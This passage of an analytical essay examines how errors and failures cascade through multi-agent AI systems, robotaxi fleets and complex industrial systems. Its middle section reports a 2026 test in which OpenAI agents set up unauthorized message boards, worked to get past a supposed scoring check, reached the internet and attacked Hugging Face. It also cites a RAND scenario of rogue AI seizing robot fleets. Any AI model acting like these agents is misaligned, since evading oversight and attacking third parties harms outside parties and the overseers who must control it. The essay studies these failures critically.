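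Xie and colleagues also derived a warning sign, which is that a claim tends to spread at first if *β* times a measure of how strongly the network's links feed back into one another is greater than *δ*. With *δ* this close to zero, almost any network with feedback meets this condition, so it would rarely help a designer choose between layouts. The low *δ* is more informative, because it means that agents almost never gave up the false claim once they had adopted it. However, the model was fitted to the same experiments it describes, and a deliberately planted claim may be more persistent than an ordinary mistake.

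### When another agent helps

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in the main experiment of *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 short chains of agents without relying on a planted error. The agents were built on three different models and answered questions from ten fields. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. Jamshidi and colleagues split the answers into separate claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them. In chains of three agents, this score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so later agents seemed to remove unsupported claims.

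However, factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. If the later agents had mainly replaced false statements with true ones, accuracy should have risen. They may instead have removed doubtful statements along with some correct ones. The experiment shows that errors don't have to grow as they pass down a chain, but it is weaker evidence that extra agents make the final answer more accurate.

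A simple calculation shows when another agent helps. Suppose each new agent corrects an existing error with probability *c* and spoils a correct answer with probability *e*. As the chain gets longer, the share of wrong answers approaches

*e* / (*e* + *c*)

Suppose agents review an answer one after another, and each reviewer corrects 30 percent of wrong answers but makes 5 percent of right answers wrong. As more reviewers are added, the error rate approaches 14 percent. If the first agent is wrong 20 percent of the time, one reviewer lowers the error rate to 18 percent. If reviewers correct only 10 percent of wrong answers, the error rate approaches 33 percent, and the first reviewer raises it from 20 to 22 percent. Adding reviewers helps only if the first agent's error rate is higher than this long-run rate.

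A reviewing agent is more likely to correct an error if it can run the code or look up the original document, because that evidence doesn't come from the previous agent. A reviewer that sees only the previous answer has to rely on its own model, and different models often make the same mistakes.

### Copied instructions and imitation

An instruction can spread without any agent accepting a false claim, as long as the agents that follow it also pass it on. If every agent carrying the instruction passed it to one new agent per round, the number of carriers would double each round, and the instruction would reach a million agents in 20 rounds. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, reaching a million would take about 145 rounds. If agents dropped the instruction faster than they passed it on, it would die out.

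In Agent Smith, a 2024 simulation of up to a million agents that talked in random pairs, a harmful image placed in one agent's memory quickly spread to nearly all of them. The agents were all copies of one model, which made the spread easier. That model is now long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how easily current models would pass on such an input.

Imitation can mislead a group even if every member reasons sensibly. Suppose agents choose in turn between two methods, and each has private evidence that favors the better method 70 percent of the time. They can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agents choose the same method, the third has good reason to follow them even if its own evidence disagrees, and so does every agent after it. Economists call this an informational cascade.

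The first two agents are both wrong 9 percent of the time. If they disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. This assumes that an agent with evenly balanced reasons follows its own evidence. The group eventually settles on the worse method about 16 percent of the time, however large it is. If 101 agents with independent evidence chose without seeing one another's choices, a majority would almost never be wrong.

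### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found a way to leave one another messages, and many of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

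Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. The attack became widespread on July 11, when one agent reported a breakthrough and another confirmed it. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, though some may have joined only briefly.

Much of this activity stemmed from a false assumption that an automatic scorer would read the agents' transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. The agents had inferred this from a paper about the test, but OpenAI did not use such a check. According to METR, the agents already had answers that would have passed. The agent that started the main board passed the assumption on to a successor, which then assigned hundreds of tasks to other agents, most of them meant to get past the supposed check. The attack grew out of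 this work and seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents did correct some other mistakes. When their software environments restarted unexpectedly, an early theory was that memory had run short. It lost support after other agents reported restarts without a shortage. When a prediction about the next wave of restarts failed, the agents quickly rejected that too. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because scoring happened only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working. This difference fits the idea that a group corrects errors when its members can get fresh evidence, though METR did not test that explanation.

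Agents also passed instructions to one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from the successor agent. But direct orders do not seem to have been the main reason agents joined the attack. METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The AI identified an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, a direct assignment or division of labor in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

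### Contagion or a common cause?

The rapid rise in participation looks like contagion, but similarities among the agents may also have contributed. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Similar agents with the same problem might have seen the same opportunity in the breakthrough even if they had not known that others were joining.

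The board must have had some effect, because agents used it to share discoveries that most of them had not made themselves. It is harder to tell how much seeing others take part influenced them. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it does not compare them with similar agents that had the same information but could not see one another's actions.

A less harmful habit shows how copying and independent invention can look alike. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. The idea then spread, and METR found that a later agent inspected someone else's mailbox and explicitly decided to adopt the convention. The agents' recorded reasoning made it possible to tell copying from independent invention, whereas a count of mailboxes would have made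 all these cases look like copying.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One concluded that it was malicious and stayed out, and another continued the attack but avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's servers. METR found that such hesitation rarely limited what the agents did.

In its investigation, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read the transcripts. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so judgments about the agents' motives are less certain than the participation figures, which can be checked against the messages.

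Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down rather than because they decided to stop. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

### From simulations to deployed systems

The incident was a gray swan for OpenAI. Nobody could reasonably have predicted the date or the target, but the company had already seen agents communicate without permission and get around their restrictions. In May, its agents had improvised a message board, and some had used shared information to reach the internet. On June 27, staff investigating an alert found another improvised board but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

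OpenAI describes the causes as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These causes were closely related, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for outside help, and those that could work longer were more likely to find the board. As with the Iberian blackout, the combination was therefore more likely than it seems.

Simulations usually leave out how links between agents form, because the researcher decides in advance who can communicate with whom. Xie and colleagues could compare a hub with a decentralized network because they knew the links. In July, the agents created the links themselves, and a diagram of OpenAI's design would have shown thousands of separate agents. A simulation can show how an error might spread through a known network, but a developer also has to check whether the agents have links missing from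 that network.

Deployed systems also have protections that these tests lacked, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during the test more than 100-fold. In preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI produced these results itself, in tests of behavior it already knew to look for.

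Whether even a hundredfold reduction is enough depends on the number of agents. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 would start something like the message board. Among 10,000 agents, about ten would do so. With the reduction, there would be about a 10 percent chance that any of them would, but a company running a million agents could again expect about ten starts. How far each one spread would depend on whether the other agents had also become less willing to join.

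## Robot fleets that stop together

Unlike OpenAI's agents when they stopped working in July, a car that stops working on the road is still in the way. Engineers who design driverless cars therefore have to decide in advance what a car should do when it cannot continue safely. They call the state it should reach a minimal-risk condition, which usually means standing still, preferably at the side of the road.

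Stopping is a sensible default for a single car. A stationary car won't run anyone over, other drivers can go around it, and a recovery crew can fetch it. But the last two advantages shrink as more cars stop. On a road with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car leaves a lane free, but two side by side block all traffic in that direction. If a company has five recovery crews and each needs half an hour per car, clearing 100 cars takes ten hours. The danger of stopping therefore depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing, which software that evaluates each car separately doesn't take into account.

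### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. A waiting car has not reached a minimal-risk condition, because it will drive on once the answer comes, but it still blocks the traffic behind it.

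According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) put the spike at about 5 p.m., about five hours after the first signals went dark. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

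Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that people had to retrieve 62 cars. KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both gave the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis (more than 1,500), though each car made about two stops on average.

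Waymo's count includes ordinary traffic jams, so not all the stops happened at dark signals. Even if they had, at least three quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have been made without one of these stops. A fleet can therefore do well at most intersections and still obstruct a city. The stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing time. The true total could be far higher, but SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars blocked traffic.

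The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed together with the police, fire and emergency departments. It describes three emergencies that Waymo cars made worse:

- Firefighters on their way to the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
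- A car blocked a fire crew heading to another fire shortly after 5:30 p.m. A dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

The first of these happened well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain all the trouble. Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the early hours. That could still be true if that car stopped for another reason.

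Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it. The blackout had also increased 911 calls by about 40 percent, so the city had little time to spare for the cars. SFMTA found 42 reports of incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but concedes that the harm the cars did is hard to separate from the harm the blackout did.

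Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might have had to free them in a particular order. This resembles a metastable failure, but the blackout was still going on, so these figures don't show whether the jam would have outlasted it.

### How remote assistants fall behind

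Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. That is 2,000 minutes of work per hour, which keeps about 33 people busy, so the company employs 40 to have some margin. If a blackout makes each car ask ten times an hour, the company needs about 333 people, and it can hardly find another 293 trained assistants within minutes.

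The line of waiting cars does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting asks no further questions. Forty assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, so 1,000 cars take 50 minutes to get one answer each. A car that would ask ten times an hour if it never had to wait drives for four minutes between answers. It therefore spends 4 of every 50 minutes driving, 2 getting an answer and 44 waiting. The table shows what the fleet is doing at a typical moment:

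| | Ordinary day | Blackout, 40 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 967 cars | 80 cars |
| Getting an answer | 33 cars | 40 cars |
| Waiting for an assistant | Almost none | 880 cars |

If the blackout hit the whole fleet at once, only about 150 cars would still be driving after ten minutes. As with the three servers, the owner would see no warning of this on an ordinary day.

Waymo has not published how long its remote assistants take to answer a car's request. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said that it had about 70 assistants for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 had been on duty, had helped only the 829 cars and had needed two minutes per answer, they could have handled 2,100 requests an hour, or about 2.5 per car. Waymo's assistants may well answer faster,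 and the company says it can add assistants when demand rises.

Reducing the number of requests would probably work better than hiring more assistants. Waymo told the CPUC that it can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context at dark signals and request help less often. In the example, the original 40 assistants could cope if a change removed nine out of ten requests. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests so that staff can react sooner.

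### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at around 9 p.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) cites a police statement that a "system malfunction" had halted more than 100 cars and injured nobody.

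One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an emergency button, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to leave because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that some cars were stopped for more than 30 minutes, that the app still showed trips as normal, and that passengers could not reach customer service. Despite the police statement about injuries, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped taxis from behind.

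In San Francisco, a short stop at an intersection was reasonable for each car and became a problem mainly because so many cars stopped. In Wuhan, stopping in the middle lane of a fast road was dangerous even for one car. Having so many stopped cars increased the danger because the company could not send staff to all of them within five minutes.

The cause was unclear in the first days. Police were investigating, according to Firstpost, and Baidu had not explained the failure as of April 2, according to Caixin Global (2026). Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems, according to EVMagz. Analysts in TechNode (2026) suspected either a fault in communication with the company's cloud computers or a flaw in the software. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency thought broken communication links were the likely cause.

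Lost communication, a bad software update or a fault in a central server would each explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time. Caixin Global puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times says hundreds. If every car had lost its connection, one might expect more than about 100 to stop, unless many were parked or the police count was incomplete.

If the experts are right, the case shows a problem with having cars stop whenever they lose their connection. A single car that loses contact may have a broken radio or a more serious fault, and it can't get remote help, so stopping is defensible. When 100 cars lose contact together, the fault is almost certainly elsewhere and the cars are probably fine. But a disconnected car can't directly tell which has happened, so its designers have to choose one response for both situations. If they have it drive to the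 next exit before stopping, for example, they have to accept that nobody could intervene for a few minutes.

### Who could have expected this?

Both stoppages were easily conceivable beforehand. By August 2023, the CPUC was already asking Waymo and Cruise how often their cars had stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco and how remote operators dealt with emergencies. At the same hearing, City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) warned that growing interference from driverless cars would undermine already stretched emergency services. In another filing, SFMTA complained that the CPUC had evidence of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars had disrupted the streets.

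These warnings were mostly about cars that stopped one at a time. The closest near miss came on June 8, 2025, when the city had activated its emergency center. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo did not deal with the problem until the mayor sent a text message. The incident was a good reason to put more people on the hotline, but it did not show that a blackout would also overwhelm the remote assistants.

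Waymo was in a better position to foresee that. It had introduced the confirmation requests when it had few cars, and says they worked during smaller outages. It could have multiplied the requests per car in those outages by the new fleet size and compared the result with the number of assistants. Even this rough calculation might have shown a shortage.

The frequency test is harder to pass. Few cities have had hundreds of driverless cars on the road during a large blackout, and each day gives only one trial of whether a fleet will stop together, no matter how many cars it has. Nobody could have reliably estimated the probability of either event.

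Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but it had not adapted the confirmation requests to its larger fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

In its filing, Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge. SFMTA replied that widespread power cuts, communication outages and earthquakes will happen, however companies describe them. The San Francisco stoppage was a gray swan for Waymo because this type of event was foreseeable, even though the particular combination was new. The Wuhan stoppage was also a gray swan for Baidu. Its engineers may not have foreseen the specific fault, but the San Francisco stoppage three months earlier had shown that a fleet could stop in traffic all over a city.

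### Rules for whole fleets

In 2024, before either stoppage, California passed a law on emergencies involving driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued detailed rules in 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, less than a hundredth of the length of the longest call in December. Emergency officials can also draw an electronic boundary around an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. These emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

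The rules would have helped the dispatcher who waited on the hotline, but they do less to address the causes of a mass stop. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still have too few remote assistants to free the cars. An order to leave an area works best if it arrives before the cars have stopped there, and it can't reach cars that have lost contact with the company, as the cars in Wuhan may have.

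San Francisco has asked the state for broader rules that would require each company to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size, consult the city about it, test it in joint exercises, and disclose where and for how long its cars stop. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking, because the company had already found ways to prevent a repeat.

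Waymo's fixes are aimed at blackouts, but the next emergency may be different. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and the mobile network together, so that cars would need to request help more often but have no way to do so. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, think companies should have to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes more sense than a rule for each car, because a company with ten cars could send someone to each of them, while a company with 1,000 needs a plan that doesn't depend on that.

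The city's request for data also seems reasonable, because planners can't tell from the total number of stops alone whether a fleet would block a fire station or an evacuation route.

### Stoppages and crash records

Waymo's best argument is its crash record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studied automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that the software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

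A crash rate per mile also leaves out harm from delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. The fleet's benefit may still outweigh that harm. Suppose a fleet prevents 50 serious injuries a year and stops during an emergency once in ten years. People would still be safer with the fleet unless that one stop led to more than 500 serious injuries. But a company can usually keep the benefit and reduce the harm by employing more assistants or improving its hotline.

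Making the cars less cautious is a riskier remedy. After the blackout, Waymo promised an update that would let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". Fewer cars should then block the road, but if the cars send fewer questions to the assistants, the assistants will have fewer chances to correct mistakes. The added risk depends on how often the assistants used to say no, which Waymo has not reported.

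In two later incidents, cars kept driving when they should have stopped, though nothing suggests that the update was to blame. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its service in six cities after cars drove onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. Six days later, the DMV banned the company's driverless freeway operations, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety," and Waymo paused such rides in all its other markets.

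Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But because the cars share software, a company that finds a serious flaw may have to withdraw its whole fleet. A planned withdrawal does far less damage than a sudden stop, because the cars can finish their trips and return to their depots.

### Warehouse robots, drones and humanoids

Other robots also share software, remote staff and communication networks, so they could stop together for the same reasons. The consequences would depend on where the robots were and what they were doing. The two robotaxi stoppages are evidence only about cars, so what follows is mostly inferred from how other robots work.

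Warehouse robots are the easiest case. They can usually stop where they are, on a floor closed to the public, though they may block the aisles and one another. The warehouse owner bears most of the losses and so has a good reason to prepare, whereas a robotaxi company bears only part of the harm when its cars delay an ambulance.

A drone can stop in the air only until its battery runs out. Suppose 100 drones lose their automatic navigation with ten minutes of battery left, and ten remote pilots each need two minutes to land one. The pilots can land 50 drones, and the other 50 have to come down without a pilot's help. A long line of waiting cars is a nuisance and may become dangerous, but it has no such fixed time limit.

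Stopping may not be safe for humanoid robots either. A robot that walks on two legs can fall if its motors switch off, and one lifting a patient out of bed has to finish the movement or reverse it. A humanoid robot's minimal-risk condition would depend on its task, which makes it harder to specify and test than a roadside stop.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, recommends that a malfunctioning robot's first priority be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to go to a safe place and wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land would need a place where it could crash without killing anyone.

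Vermeer and colleagues are mainly concerned about deliberate attack. They imagine a hostile state, or an AI system beyond human control, taking over large numbers of robots through a weakness the robots share. In one scenario, robots and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services away. This is a projection, and they don't estimate how likely it is. It also assumes AI with human-level general abilities and robots far more capable and numerous than today's. The blocked highways are the least speculative part, because driverless cars in San Francisco have obstructed firefighters and an ambulance without any attacker.

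Some of the paper's proposals could create new ways for a fleet to stop together. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that regulators require robots to carry a receiver for wireless shutdown commands, which would help the authorities stop a hijacked fleet. But if one command can stop every robot, a false alarm or a stolen password could also stop them all. They also propose that robots install software updates only while connected to an authorized charging station. That would prevent a faulty update from stopping a robot halfway across a street, but the update could still disable the whole fleet overnight as the robots charged.

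## Whether such accidents are unavoidable, and whether AI makes them larger

Many of the failures described so far look preventable in hindsight. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that extra warnings and safeguards will never be enough in some systems, and may even create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. He called an accident "normal" if it follows from the character of the system, however rarely it happens.

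His argument has three premises. Small faults in complex systems combine in ways that nobody foresees. Tight coupling leaves too little time to correct them. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need central control and local discretion at once, which is very hard to arrange.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the argument from an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, one of its reactors was running at 97 percent power when a pump stopped (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 2016). The reactor soon lost the water flow that carried away its heat. Two valves left closed since a routine test blocked the backup supply.

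Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the plant had added a control-room indicator for this valve after an earlier failure. But the indicator showed only whether the controls had sent a signal to close the valve, so the operators believed that the valve had closed.

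Emergency pumps began to inject water, but the operators cut them back because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a vessel that controls the reactor's pressure. They had learned not to let it fill completely, and they had no direct reading of the water level around the core. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thought all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was happening.

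Perrow counted four failures, and thought the staff would have handled any one of them easily.

### Combinations nobody foresees

A rough calculation shows why such combinations might be inevitable. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible combinations of three parts. Suppose one combination in a million is dangerous, which leaves 166. Suppose also that each part is out of order on 1 day in 100, independently of the others. Each dangerous combination then occurs about once in a million days, but one of the 166 occurs about every 16 years. Across an industry with 70 such plants, that is about four a year. Downer (2010) explains Perrow's idea in much the same way in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, arguing that with billions of possible interactions, some billion-to-one coincidences are almost certain to happen.

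An accident can therefore be inevitable somewhere in an industry even if each particular accident was avoidable. Perrow needs the stronger claim that nobody could have identified the dangerous combination beforehand.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that very few accidents fit this description, and that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined to determine which accidents the theory covers. Perrow himself conceded much of the first point. He considered the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Bhopal chemical release, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill clearly avoidable, because people had made large mistakes. Yet a sympathetic review of his book, MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), says that these same disasters bore out his warnings perfectly, which suggests that Hopkins is right about the definitions.

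Perrow distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from those in which components interact unexpectedly. This distinction depends partly on what counts as a component. RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'* points out that the interface between two components can also count as a component, in which case a bad interaction is a component failure too.

Hopkins also disputes Perrow's main example. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) argues that management failures explain the accident, especially failures to pass on information. The strongest evidence is an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency water in the same way. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo asking the company to warn other plants about that mistake.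 His colleagues spent months trying to get a decision from the customer service department, and the warning did not go out until after Three Mile Island.

Perrow knew about the memo, and replied that warnings stand out only in retrospect. US plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and Babcock and Wilcox had other matters that seemed more urgent. But the memo described the fault, the operators' mistake and the remedy, and it came from the company's own investigator. Perrow's reply would be a good answer only for a vaguer warning. Three Mile Island was a gray swan by the definitions used here, at least for the company.

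Hopkins's explanation may still make prevention sound too easy. Some of the company's experts had held up the memo because they feared that following it would fill the pressurizer and damage the plant. The company sent out the new instructions after the accident, but within months they proved dangerous at another plant, so the company made them more like the old ones. Better communication would have delivered the warning, but the engineers did not yet know exactly what the operators should do.

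Downer proposes a separate category, the epistemic accident, for accidents caused by well-founded but wrong beliefs. In one example from 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii and a flight attendant died. Engineers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels so that any tear would stop at the edge of one or two, and they had good reasons to trust this design. Downer expects epistemic accidents mostly in highly innovative systems. Unlike Perrow's coincidences, they are likely to happen again until somebody corrects the belief, so engineers can learn from them.

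### Too little time

The reactors at Three Mile Island were unusually tightly coupled. Their steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their water supply, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other designs. Perrow notes that the design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped.

That also shows the coupling was a choice. After the accident, Babcock and Wilcox gave up the advantage and made the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, so it relied less on the relief valve.

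*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) mainly criticizes Perrow for basing his pessimistic conclusion on redundancy, the only engineering remedy he considered. The paper agrees with him that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary complexity or loosen the links between parts. Nor do they have to foresee every path to disaster, because some protections, such as lifeboats, are useful whatever the cause.

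This criticism seems right about the word "inevitable", but Perrow's later summary of his theory agrees with it more than Dulac and colleagues suggest. In that summary, he recommended abandoning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He observed that almost all industries that began with complex, tightly coupled systems had found ways to make them less so. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether owners will pay for such changes. Perrow's example is a Canadian reactor design that was reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American one, but much less efficient.

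Loose coupling can also make a system less safe. Perrow argued in 1981 that it makes warnings less likely to get through. The nuclear industry's companies, laboratories and regulators were only loosely connected, which is partly why news of the Ohio incident never reached the Pennsylvania plant.

### Central control and local judgment

A tightly coupled system needs centralized control, because only people at the top can see the state of the whole, and they have to impose a quick, uniform response. A complex system needs decentralized control, because the operators closest to the equipment are most likely to understand an unexpected combination of faults and need freedom to depart from the rules. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organization to have both at once.

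The accidents at Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island in 1979 give some support to the case for local judgment. The American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* reports that the two plants and their operators behaved almost identically for the first 20 minutes. Then an operator at Davis-Besse realized what was wrong and stopped the loss of coolant. But his problem was easier, because his reactor was running at only about 9 percent of capacity.

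Another group of researchers thought well-run organizations could escape the dilemma. They studied "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, which seemed to run hazardous operations with very few accidents. According to them, such organizations agree that safety comes first, learn from near misses, keep plenty of backups, and train people so thoroughly that central rules and local decisions rarely conflict.

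Dulac and colleagues reply that these organizations are poor counterexamples because their work is neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited connections and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing, and their accident rate is still relatively high. The researchers also described people who knew almost everything technical about their work. The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers for its more than 4,000 critical components, which allowed it to fly with possible problems unresolved.

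Dulac and colleagues also criticize a definition under which an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any surviving organization would qualify, because someone can imagine a failure at any moment. Accidents per flight or per year would be a fairer comparison.

The research on reliable organizations is therefore good evidence that simple rules, slack and practice work together, but it doesn't refute Perrow's claim about systems that lack slack.

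### Sagan and nuclear weapons

The US nuclear forces were a harder test. They had complex warning systems, little time to respond, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Scott Sagan, in *The limits of safety* (1993), found many dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack. Sagan compared the incidents with both theories and concluded that Perrow's explained them better.

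*Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, also adds to the theory by giving three reasons why these organizations could not become as safe as they hoped. Extra safety devices often produced hidden failures that several devices shared. Tight coupling spread failures quickly. Members of the organizations had their own interests to protect, which limited what they learned from near accidents.

No accidental nuclear war has happened, which may mean that the safeguards worked, even if they looked untidy. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns against drawing that conclusion from the record, using the example of a turkey that is well fed until the day it is killed. By the rule of three, about 80 years without an accidental war are compatible with a chance of nearly 4 percent a year, so the record can't show either that the risk is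 acceptable or that such a war is inevitable. The near misses Sagan describes are better evidence because they reveal which safeguards had already failed, though not how likely the remaining ones were to fail.

### The same argument about AI

The argument that AI will make such failures worse is similar. More functions depend on AI, and many of them rely on a few models and providers. AI systems act faster than people can intervene, and their rare failures escape testing. Failures that affect several functions at once should therefore become larger or more frequent.

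Most of the evidence that more functions depend on AI shows only that more people use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that adoption has been faster than it was for personal computers. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) had expected AI to spread through society in a way that space shuttles and reactors never did, so that even its rarest malfunctions would eventually occur somewhere. But someone who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write them without it, whereas a utility that has dismissed its dispatchers may be unable to run its plants by hand. If hospitals, utilities and banks kept working normally through outages at large AI providers, the claim that more functions depend on AI would be wrong or at least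 premature.

Reliance on a few AI models matters because systems that use them can make the same errors. Researchers have measured shared errors in tests, even among models from different companies, but those tests don't show how many important functions use each model. A regulator could check this by listing critical functions along with the model, cloud provider and backup behind each. If the list showed many suppliers whose systems rarely erred or went down together, the premise that critical functions rely on a few models with shared failures would be wrong.

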